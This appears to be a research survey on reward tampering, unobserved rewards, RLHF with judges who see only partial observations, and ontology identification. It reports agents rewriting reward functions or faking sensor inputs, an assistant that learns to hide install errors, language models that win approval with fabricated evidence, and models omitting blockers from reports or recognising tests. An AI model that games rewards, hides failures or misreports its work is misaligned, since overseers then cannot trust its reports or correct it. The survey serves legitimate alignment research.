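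In one example, an agent is meant to push diamonds into a goal area, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees there. It can also tape pictures of diamonds to its lens. The agent gets the highest reward by covering its lens with these pictures and then walking to the goal area.

If the reward depends on the agent's beliefs instead, the pictures don't increase it. The agent's history includes taping them up, so with an accurate model it will infer that the extra diamonds it sees are only pictures. But its actions can also change the model, which shapes its beliefs and therefore its reward, so it might still gain reward by making the model false. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues have the agent judge every plan by its current model, on the assumption that it will go on using that model. A plan to make itself believe in a thousand diamonds then scores badly, because the current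 model predicts that there won't be any.

### Changing the reward function

The program that calculates the reward is also part of the world, so an agent may be able to rewrite it. Everitt and colleagues study this with another grid, where the reward function at first mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. A user corrects it if the agent passes by. The agent can also use switches to change the reward function itself.

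| What the agent maximizes | What it does |
|---|---|
| The rewards it will receive, from whatever reward function is then in place | Changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both |
| Future rewards by its present function, knowing that a new function would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Future rewards by its present function, planning as if it will always follow that function | Neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds |
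| The reward the user intends, with what the user provides as evidence | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The second agent protects a mistaken goal, even though it has no interest in a falsely high reward. The third has no reason to influence its reward function. It also doesn't prepare for corrections, so it might spend the morning moving rocks into the goal area and the afternoon moving them out again. The fourth does prepare, but it may go too far in seeking evidence, for example by interrogating the user. It may also ignore a genuine correction if its assumptions about how users behave are wrong.

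These results require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent may have a reason to change it, perhaps to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

A reward on beliefs also has to interpret those beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence that the cup is whole as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first would encourage the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the second. Hibbard's agent has the same difficulty from the start, since the designer must specify something like "John Smith is healthy" before the agent has learned a model in which to find John Smith. (Matching an agent's concepts to ours is a large problem in itself.)

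The model must also be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard points out that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. None of these designs would have helped with the boat in the lagoon, because it hadn't tampered with anything and would have earned just as much reward for accurately believing that it was hitting targets.

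### Rewards that the agent never perceives

A reward on beliefs is useful only if the agent can learn something about what people value from its observations. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy asks when an agent can learn to pursue something it doesn't perceive. People often do this. For instance, someone in Dominica may donate to the Against Malaria Foundation to save a life in Africa, and usually won't see the result.

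Kosoy starts with a case where learning is impossible. Suppose there are two buttons and two hidden states, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. Under one hypothesis, the left button leads to the good state and the right button to the bad one, and under the other, the buttons are reversed. No button press does permanent damage, but the agent always observes the same thing, so it will never find out which hypothesis is true, however long it experiments. If both are equally likely, it earns 0.5 per step on average, whereas an agent that knew the truth would earn 1.

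We could replace the hidden reward with the reward the agent expects, given its history. This doesn't change which policies are best, but it hides the failure. The expected reward is 0.5 whichever button the agent presses, so the agent is doing as well as possible by that measure.

The difficulty is that the two states have different rewards, but no one could observe any difference between them. Caring about that difference is like caring about a god whose existence has no effect we could ever detect. Caring about people in Africa is different, because someone can check whether they are alive.

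Kosoy therefore defines states by their observable consequences. An "instrumental state" specifies how likely the agent would be to observe each thing after any series of actions. Two states with all the same probabilities count as one and must have the same reward. If the agent could never distinguish a coin toss between states A and B from a third state, C, the reward for C must be the average of the rewards for A and B. Otherwise, the reward would again depend on something undetectable. Kosoy also requires the reward to be continuous, so that very small differences in what the agent would observe can't make a large difference to the reward.

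Rewards of this kind are exactly the ones that an experiment can estimate. An experiment here consists of a policy that is certain to stop eventually and a rule that turns the agent's observations into a number. Kosoy proves that every such reward has an experiment whose average result equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. Conversely, every experiment defines a reward of this kind.

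The agent doesn't need to run the experiment every time it earns the reward. In Kosoy's example, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this sets the machinery moving and ruins whatever the agent has made. It should therefore look occasionally to learn which levers work, and keep the shutter closed the rest of the time.

Kosoy proves that an agent can learn to act well in settings like this by alternating ordinary work with experiments. The proof covers the case where the agent sees which state it is in but doesn't know what that state is worth. For example, a robot that sorts metal balls by weight may be able to tell gold from silver by colour without knowing which is heavier. The proof requires that the experiment take a limited time on average and that the agent be unable to make an irreversible mistake.

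Some human values don't fit this definition. If the robot reads the owner's private letters and leaves no trace, no experiment on the present state of the house can reveal that it did. Kosoy considers rewards that depend on the agent's history as well as the present state, and these could penalise a robot that remembers reading the letters. But like utilities over whole histories, these rewards can make any behaviour optimal.

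The agent's own death is a harder case. Suppose a bodyguard robot earns 1 for every step on which its client is alive and 0 otherwise, and the only way to stop a bullet is to jump in front of it. If the robot observes nothing after its destruction, every later outcome belongs to the same instrumental state and has the same reward, whether or not the client survives. If that reward is 0, the robot has no reason to jump. If it is 0.5, the robot will jump to save the client, but it will also jump when this can't save them, and destroy itself if the client dies of something else.

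Kosoy considers several possible solutions. We could imagine the robot as a ghost that goes on observing the world, but that seems fragile. We could allow rewards on hidden states again, but then we would lose the guarantee that the agent can learn. The most promising idea may be to have the agent consult an adviser before it does anything irreversible, and let the adviser judge when a sacrifice is worthwhile. Kosoy postponed the proof that this works.

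### Rewards that are sometimes visible

A robot's task stays the same when the supervisor who gives it rewards leaves the room. Researchers model this situation with a monitored Markov decision process, in which a second process, the monitor, shows the agent either its true reward or nothing. The agent should maximize all its rewards, including those it doesn't see.

If some rewards are never visible, the agent may be unable to find out which policy is best. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have the agent assume the worst about those rewards. In their illustration, one path leads to a snake, another to gold bars, and a third to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never see what the third path brings, so it assumes a snake and takes the gold.

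If the agent assumed the worst from the beginning, it might never discover rewards that it could see with more effort. Their algorithm therefore sets aside some episodes just for trying to observe new rewards. They prove that it comes close to the best worst-case policy after a limited number of poor decisions, the first such guarantee for monitored MDPs. The limit grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If the monitor shows a reward only one time in twenty, the limit is twenty times as high as when it always does. The algorithm clearly beat the best earlier method in 43 of 48 test environments and did about as well in the other five.

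Assuming the worst makes sense for a robot outside a room it knows nothing about, but it is less appealing as a general attitude to things we can't see. A donor who assumed the worst would have no reason to give to a charity abroad whose results they could never check.

The alternative is to generalise from the rewards the agent sees. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) test this in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* with a simulated robot that looks after eight plants. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. In one experiment, the robot can choose to see its reward on any step, but it loses 0.2 each time it does. A robot that learned to predict the rewards soon stopped checking them and went on watering correctly. A robot that treated every unseen reward as zero never stopped checking, because it valued watering a dry plant at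 0.8 when it checked and at zero when it didn't.

Such predictions let robots behave almost optimally even in environments where some rewards are never visible. No method can succeed there without further assumptions, and these predictions depend on unmonitored plants resembling monitored ones. When the resemblance misled the robots, they predicted the wrong rewards and behaved badly. Mohammedalamen and Bowling reduced this problem by training several reward predictors and choosing a policy that does well according to the most pessimistic of them. This makes the robot cautious where the predictors disagree, but it doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

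An agent can often get a reliable signal with more effort than the unreliable one it always has. Rui Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the unreliable signal alone isn't enough when two possible worlds look alike but reverse which outcomes are good, much like Kosoy's two buttons. But the agent may not need to verify much. Wang trained a language model on arithmetic using a reward model it could exploit, and the language model's accuracy fell from 82 to 32 per cent. When Wang verified 5 per cent of the answers and used them to correct the reward, accuracy reached 98 per cent, the same as when every answer was verified.

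For example, suppose the reward model gives a wrong answer 0.9 when it deserves 0, and each answer has a 5 per cent chance of being verified. An unverified answer keeps the 0.9. When an answer is verified, the correction adds the error divided by the chance of verification, so the reward becomes 0.9 + (−0.9 / 0.05) = −17.1. The average reward is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × (−17.1) = 0, so in the long run the model being trained gains nothing by fooling the reward model.

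Verifying only the final outcome can be wasteful when success depends on several hidden facts at once. In one of Wang's tests with four such facts, learning only from verified outcomes cost 87 times as much as also paying to reveal the individual facts during training.

All of this requires a verifier that can tell whether the outcome was good. This is easy in arithmetic, but for a robot that cleans a kitchen, the verifier is usually a person, who may also miss a mess behind the sofa.

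## What if the people who judge the agent cannot see the state?

Companies that train chatbots have no formula for a good answer, so they ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a judge compares two histories, such as two attempts at the same task, and picks the better one. A program fits a reward function to many such choices, and the agent then trains on that reward.

In theory, this works very well if the judge sees everything that happens. The usual assumption is that the judge is noisily rational, and picks history h over history k with probability

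σ(β(G(h) − G(k))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

G is the return according to the judge's own values, and β measures how reliably the judge picks the better history. If β is 1 and the judge picks h 73 per cent of the time, the return of h is 1 higher than that of the other history. Enough comparisons therefore give the difference between any two returns, which determines the return function up to a harmless added constant.

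Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when the agent sees the state but the judge sees only observations. After observing o, the judge believes that each possible history h′ happened with probability B(h′ | o), and rates what they saw by the average return under those beliefs. Standard RLHF ignores this and treats the choices as if the judge had seen the real histories. If each state always produces the same observation, it learns the observation return,

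G_obs(h) = Σ B(h′ | O(h)) × G(h′),

where O(h) is what the judge sees when h happens, and the sum runs over all histories h′. This is how good a history looks, and RLHF trains the agent to maximise it.

### An installation log

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs software on a user's computer. It should first install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. The judge reads only the log. The assistant can add a short command that suppresses error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log.

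Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts another 1. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose the judge considers these equally likely.

| What happens | What the log shows | True return | Apparent return |
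|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0 | −3 |
| CUDA fails for lack of drivers, error hidden | Nothing | −6 | −3 |
| CUDA fails for lack of drivers, error shown | CUDA error | −5 | −5 |
| Drivers installed, CUDA not tried | Drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Drivers installed, CUDA fails, error hidden | Drivers | −5 | −2 |
| Drivers installed, CUDA fails, error shown | Drivers, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| Both installed, with or without suppression | Drivers, CUDA | 11 | 11 |

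If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an assistant that installs the drivers and then tries to install CUDA without suppressing errors has a true and apparent expected return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5. An assistant that suppresses errors has a true expected return of only 3 but an apparent one of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, so RLHF trains the assistant to suppress errors.

A more suspicious judge would prevent this. With these numbers, the assistant tries CUDA openly once the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. But suspicion causes a different problem when CUDA is unlikely to work. If it installs successfully only one time in ten, the best policy is to install the drivers and stop, which returns 1, whereas trying CUDA openly has an expected return of −2.5. A judge who is 90 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure values stopping at 0.1 × 1 +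 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4 and trying openly at −2.5. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

In this case, stopping never looks best to the people judging the assistant, however suspicious they are. If the assistant tries CUDA with errors suppressed, a failure looks exactly like stopping and a success looks much better.

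### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define these two failures by how far the judge misjudges the return of each history. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent one, or zero if it doesn't. A policy's two errors are the averages of these over the histories it produces.

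- A policy shows **deceptive inflation**, compared with some reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return.
- It shows **overjustification** if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return.

When CUDA works half the time, suppressing errors raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5, which is deceptive inflation. The assistant that tries CUDA when it is unlikely to work shows overjustification. It cuts the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0, but its true return falls from 1 to −2.5. The paper compares this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work in great detail. The supervisor is better informed, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

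Their main theorem assumes that observations are deterministic. It compares a policy that is best by apparent return but not truly best with a policy that is truly best but not best by apparent return. The learned policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. To see why, note that

apparent return = true return + overestimation error − underestimation error.

The learned policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return, so it must have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. These are the two failures as defined.

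Since the theorem is little more than arithmetic, it is more useful for classifying failures than for predicting them. It doesn't show how often the learned policy falls short or by how much. "Deceptive" doesn't imply intention, because it is defined only in terms of errors and returns. Even a truly optimal policy can look better than it is.

Both failures can occur at once. In the paper's other example, the assistant has installed the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a package for numerical work. Installing NumPy is equally likely to succeed, which is worth 5, or fail, which is worth −1. By default, the log records only errors, so a log with no errors means that the assistant either installed NumPy successfully or didn't try. The assistant can also ask for a long log that records successes, but the judge dislikes reading it, which takes 1 off the value of a success. The returns,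 excluding the value of Python, are as follows.

| Policy | True return | Apparent return if the judge is 90% sure that silence means success | Apparent return if the judge is 10% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't try NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Try it with the default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Try it with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The trusting judge trains an assistant that never tries to install NumPy, since the judge gives it most of the credit anyway. This is deceptive inflation. It is also overjustification, because the judge slightly underestimates the default policy. The distrustful judge trains an assistant that always produces the long log.

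All of this depends on the judge not knowing the policy. A judge who reasoned perfectly and knew both the exact policy and how the computer worked would give correct ratings on average, even without reading the log. But someone who already knew what the assistant would do in every situation would have little need to compare its attempts.

### If engineers know what the judge believes

Part of the problem is that standard RLHF assumes the judge saw everything. If engineers knew the judge's beliefs, they could instead look for a reward function that explains the choices when averaged over those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices then determine the return function up to a constant and a remainder called the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of every return function that comes from some reward over states and averages to zero under the judge's beliefs, whatever the judge observes,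 so adding one of these functions to the true return doesn't change the judge's choices.

In the CUDA example, the ambiguity is dangerous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely, the judge's choices depend only on their average value. The true value of each is 10, but values of 110 for success with suppression and −90 for success without it would produce the same choices. An assistant trained on those values would suppress errors, even though the engineers had modelled the judge perfectly.

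The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The judge can't distinguish a quiet success from no attempt, but other histories that the judge does recognise determine the value of making no attempt, so the value of a quiet success is the only unknown. This works only because the reward is attached to states, so a state has the same value in every history. This restriction prevents a reward from expressing promises or taking turns, but here it lets engineers infer the value of something the judge never sees clearly.

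The researchers tested this with a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew. They fitted rewards to the judge's choice within each of the 28 pairs of possible histories, then calculated the best policy for each fitted reward.

| Package | Chance of success | Judge's belief when the log is silent | Standard RLHF | RLHF that models the beliefs | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Tries openly |
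| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries openly | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Doesn't try | Default log | Default log |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Long log | Default log | Default log |

Standard RLHF failed in all four cases, and modelling the judge's beliefs fixed three of them. The remaining failure, a CUDA case, comes from the ambiguity. The other CUDA case has the same ambiguity, and the researchers attribute its success to luck. These experiments confirm the theory's calculations in a tiny simulated world, but they don't test whether real judges have beliefs that anyone could write down.

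Engineers would at best know the judge's beliefs approximately. If there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, which limits the loss from training on it. The bound on the error is proportional to the size of the mistake, but it also grows when very different return functions would produce nearly the same choices. If there is ambiguity, this guarantee doesn't apply, and some return functions that fit the choices perfectly lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

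### Beliefs about a few features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball, since nobody has a probability in mind for every possible history of a computer. In a 2017 experiment they cite, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it, and people approved. An engineer who knew that people believed the hand was holding the ball could credit their approval to grasping the ball rather than to hovering in front of it.

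In this model, the return of a history is the sum of the values of its features, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. The judge calculates the same sum using how strongly they believe each feature is present. The model also covers judges who see everything but don't understand it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof too hard for them to check. It doesn't require the return to come from a reward at each step, so it can include values that violate the reward hypothesis.

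Suppose an owner rates photographs of the kitchen and cares about two features, a tidy floor and an unbroken cup. If the owner assumes that the cup is whole whenever the floor is tidy and broken whenever it isn't, we can learn from the ratings only what the two features are worth together. A rating of one photograph showing a whole cup on a messy floor would let us work out what each is worth separately. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs about the scenes they rate span all the combinations of features that can occur. The scenes needn't come from the agent's actual behaviour, so engineers could use simulations to ask about combinations that the judge would otherwise never recognise.

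The difficulty is that nobody has a list of the features a person cares about. Lang and Forré prove that a larger set of features also works if it can represent everything the person's own set can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building such a set from the internal representations of a large AI model, but haven't tried it. A larger set contains more unknown values, so the judge would presumably have to rate more varied scenes.

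### Hiding things in order to help

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that an AI assistant with the right aims would sometimes hide information from the person it is helping. In an assistance game, the person and the assistant have the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is, and the assistant has to learn it from what the person does. The paper considers games in which neither of them sees the whole state. The assistant interferes with the person's observations if it chooses an action that leaves the person less informed than another action with the same effects and the same immediate reward would.

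The paper gives three reasons for an assistant to interfere with what its owner sees. One is to pass on something that only the assistant knows. For example, an assistant might show its owner a list of ten dishwashers, know that three won't fit under the counter, and have no way to send a message. Removing those three destroys some information about them, but an owner who knows the assistant's habits learns something more useful, which is that they don't fit. If we consider the assistant's whole policy, the owner may not have lost any information, because a dishwasher's absence is informative too. The paper proves that there is always a best pair of policies for the assistant and owner with no interference in this wider sense.

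The assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. If the owner always picks whatever looks best at the moment, the assistant could hide the prices to see whether the owner cares more about noise or size. It has no such reason to interfere if the owner can tell it what they want, or plays the game optimally. Finally, hiding some facts may help a person choose better if they make more mistakes when given all the facts.

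In simulations, the assistant's incentive to interfere grew with the amount of private information it had, although interfering also destroyed information the person could have used.

A gap in the log is therefore not enough to show that an assistant has the wrong aims. Emmons and colleagues point out that someone who knows the assistant's policy for deciding what to show can still form accurate probabilities, so interference makes them less certain without misleading them. The judges in RLHF generally don't know the policy, so a gap in the log can mislead them.

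### Approval and correctness in language models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest study with real people. It trained small language models, with about 7 billion parameters each, either to answer a two-choice question about a long passage and argue for the answer, or to write a program. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges assessed outputs for 250 questions and 250 programming problems without knowing whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

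The study used two rewards for the questions. One was modeled on people's evaluations of answers to similar questions, and the other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbots' replies. For programs, the reward depended on whether they passed the two simplest tests available, because the students also relied mostly on simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
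|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' outputs were correct hardly more often than before. With the first reward, people did worse than if they had tossed a coin for each answer. They used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. After RLHF, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs became harder to read and could pass all the tests the students wrote.

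This is deceptive inflation in practice, with the model before RLHF as the reference policy. Approval rose and people overestimated the outputs more, while the outputs barely improved. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to be responsible, because models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often.

The study doesn't test the theorem, which compares the learned policy with the best possible one. It also doesn't measure overjustification or try the remedy of modelling what people believe. Its setting is slightly different too, because the people judging answers could see the whole passage but couldn't check everything in three minutes. The features model of Lang and Forré covers this, because it allows people to be wrong about things they can see. The effect sizes come from small models and two tasks,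 so they are a poor guide to the systems of 2026.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that its new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these omissions in a section called "Blocker Deception". Adding instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced them, so the models evidently often leave out obstacles that they are able to report.

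Failing to mention a missing file resembles suppressing an error message, because the user sees only the report. But OpenAI compared different models rather than one model before and after training on people's approval, so the result doesn't show that approval caused the omissions. They could be a side effect of training the models to use fewer words. The tests may also misstate how often models omit such problems in ordinary use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, and expects such tests to become more misleading over time. A better experiment would train the same model twice, once with judges who can see that the file is missing and once with judges who can't.

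## In whose terms are the states described?

A judge who can see that a file is missing already has the concept of a file. Likewise, the kitchen robot's reward table lists states such as "cup broken on the floor", so somebody has already sorted the possible arrangements of matter in the kitchen into cups, floors and breakages. A physicist could describe the same kitchen by the positions of its particles, and a neural network might represent it with thousands of learned numbers that have no names. Either description can serve as a state in an MDP, because it may be enough to predict the result of each action. But people care about happiness, friendship and consent, which appear in neither description.

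Even a robot that could detect the position of every particle in a house would need a rule for telling which arrangements of particles count as a friendship.

### The pointers problem

Suppose an AI tries to find out what you want by showing you pictures from different possible worlds and asking you to rank the worlds. In one world, there is a genocide in a distant country and hardly anyone has heard of it. The pictures probably don't show it, so you rank that world about as high as one without the genocide. If a few pictures include news reports of mass graves, you rank the worlds they come from low, and the AI may learn that you want mass killings kept out of the news.

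The AI safety researcher John Wentworth gives this example in *The Pointers Problem*. His main point is that the obvious remedy, having the AI pursue what you value rather than your estimate of it, is hard even to define.

In Wentworth's account, human values are functions of latent variables, which are quantities in a person's model of the world that the person infers rather than observes. You see a smile and infer happiness, but the smile may be a grimace. You want other people to be happy and not just to look happy to you, so your values can't depend on your estimate of their happiness. They also can't depend on a complete physical description of the world, since people had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Your values seem to depend on the true value of the latent variable, but a variable in your head has a true value only if it corresponds to something outside your head.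 The pointers problem is to work out what the variable corresponds to, in the world or in an AI's model, and what "corresponds" means.

A latent variable can fail to give the AI a usable target in several ways.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the world matches it | Someone wants ghosts to be happy |
| The AI's model has no matching variable | The AI predicts who will phone whom without using any concept of friendship |
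| The person never estimates it | You care about the happiness of people you have never thought about |
| The person's evidence doesn't settle it | You hope that someone who went missing ten years ago has had a good life |
| The person's model predicts badly | Someone trusts a remedy that makes patients worse |

The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank them. But people would have to predict the consequences with their own models, and some actions might not fit into those models, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's. Watching what people choose has a similar limit, because their choices reflect only their own estimates. People may also care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices never affect.

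An AI that plans with the human's model of the world makes the human's mistakes, but if it plans with a better model, the things the human values may not be defined in it. The same dilemma applies to Hibbard's proposal to base the reward on the agent's own model.

Wentworth thinks some words, such as "tree", probably do refer to something in the world. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that examining one tree tells you a lot about other trees.

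### Carrying a goal into a new model

An AI's model of the world may also change after its designer has matched a goal to it. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent meant to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designer has defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, and its new model may not contain atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an ontology is the set of things a model treats as existing.

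De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into the old one and look up its utility there. The translation, φ, can be uncertain, so the new utility is an average:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o),

where the sum runs over the old states o, and φ(o | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to o.

A program looks for φ and a translation in the opposite direction together, trying to make each model usable in place of the other. If you translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate back, you should get what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict the same observations for the agent. The program adjusts both translations to reduce the total mismatch.

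De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five. The table shows the best translation from ten runs, applied to this goal and to a second one, standing on square 3 of the old four-square model.

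| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as we would expect, but the other goal is less clear. The old square 3 was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and in the longer corridor those are different squares. The translation sends the agent to square 4, one step from the right end. If the designer wanted the agent two steps from the left end, this is the wrong square, and neither model contains the information needed to correct the error.

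De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too long for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. It also uses only the structure of the two models and ignores how the states are labelled. So if the agent's goal is the health of one of two identical twins, and its models treat them exactly alike, the translation may swap the twins.

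### A machine that makes diamonds

The LessWrong article *ontology identification* considers an agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal seems much easier to define than happiness, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

The designer could start with AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computer program that might be producing its observations. One of these programs may contain an accurate simulation of the world, but nobody knows its format, and there is no general way to search an arbitrary program for diamonds. An agent rewarded for pictures of diamonds would show itself pictures instead of making diamonds.

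Suppose the designer instead allows only hypotheses in which the world consists of atoms as physicists imagined them around 1900. The agent can then count carbon atoms. But real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, and the agent will find evidence of this. The simplest explanation it can consider is that a gigantic computer, made of these 1900-style atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the agent the results. The agent then cares only about diamonds in the universe that contains the computer. It isn't obvious what such an agent would do, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds in our universe.

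Common sense suggests redefining a carbon atom as one with six protons in its nucleus, but the article treats finding a general rule for such redefinitions as an open problem. Even with this definition, the original goal doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts, since it has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. The article compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees. Someone who thinks only in terms of whole persons may never need an answer. Once we think of minds as made of parts, though, we have to decide how to value a creature with some of the parts, and knowing all the facts about chimpanzee brains doesn't decide that for us.

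The agent could ask its programmers about such cases, as long as it can still identify them. If its goals define programmers as things made of atoms, it may no longer be able to identify them either.

The problem can arise without new physics. An agent with limited computing power would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. It could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about what they are made of.

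### A reporter for what the model knows

One response is to leave the AI's concepts as they are and train a second program, called a reporter, to answer questions about what the AI knows. Paul Christiano and colleagues named this problem eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains, we want the reporter to be a direct translator, which reports what the AI internally represents. Training could instead produce a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence.

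Suppose we train a reporter on 1,000 questions about whether the kitchen contains a broken cup, using the owner's answers. In 20 cases the pieces are behind the sofa, and the owner wrongly answers no. A direct translator matches 980 of the owner's answers, while a human simulator matches all 1,000, so ordinary training favors the simulator. If we remove the 20 mistakes, the two reporters do equally well, and we have no evidence about which one we trained. Choosing the simpler reporter may not help. A commenter on the LessWrong post *implications of automated ontology identification* points out that strongly favoring simplicity could rule out the direct translator, because it may have to interpret a very large and sophisticated model.

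Researchers have made some progress on practical reporters. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer questions about the internal activity of other models. When one of these other models plays Taboo, giving hints about the secret word "tree" without using it, the oracle identifies both the word and what the model is trying to do. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that further training on the activity of models with secret words can give oracles blind spots for particular concepts instead of making them better readers.

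Researchers could check the answers in the Taboo tests because they had chosen the secret word, but a reporter matters most when nobody can check its answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to address this problem by training a model under evaluators of varying quality and then, in use, asking it to satisfy an ideal one. Its success depends on the model extrapolating correctly beyond the best evaluator available, which is hard to verify because nobody can check the answers there either.

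Even a perfect translator would leave some questions open. For example, it could describe carbon-14 in complete detail, but the owner would have to decide whether it counts as carbon.

### Concepts that different minds share

Translation would be much easier if different minds tended to form the same concepts. Children can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out most of the things it might mean. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove under what conditions we can rely on different minds to form the same concepts.

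Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables. Each variable must account for the whole connection between the two parts, so that once you know it, learning about X₁ gives you no more information about X₂ (mediation). Alice's variable is natural if you can also work it out from either part alone (redundancy). Under the theorem, Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural.

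Temperature is the standard example. If a gas in a container has settled down, you can measure its temperature in either of two well-separated regions. Once you know the temperature, knowing how the molecules move in one region doesn't help you predict how they move in the other. Any model that explains what the regions have in common must therefore contain the temperature in some form.

In the proof, Bob's variable must contain whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common, because it mediates between them. Alice's variable can be worked out from either part, so it is something they have in common, and Bob's variable determines it. Conversely, if Alice's variable is a function of Bob's whichever mediating variable he uses, then it must be redundant. Bob could use X₁, since it accounts for its own connection with X₂, or he could use X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of each.

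The result also holds approximately. Suppose Carol knows nothing about a coin's bias, flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails won, then repeats the process. The first batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the second, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. By the theorem, the coin's bias then determines the winner to within about 0.12 bits.

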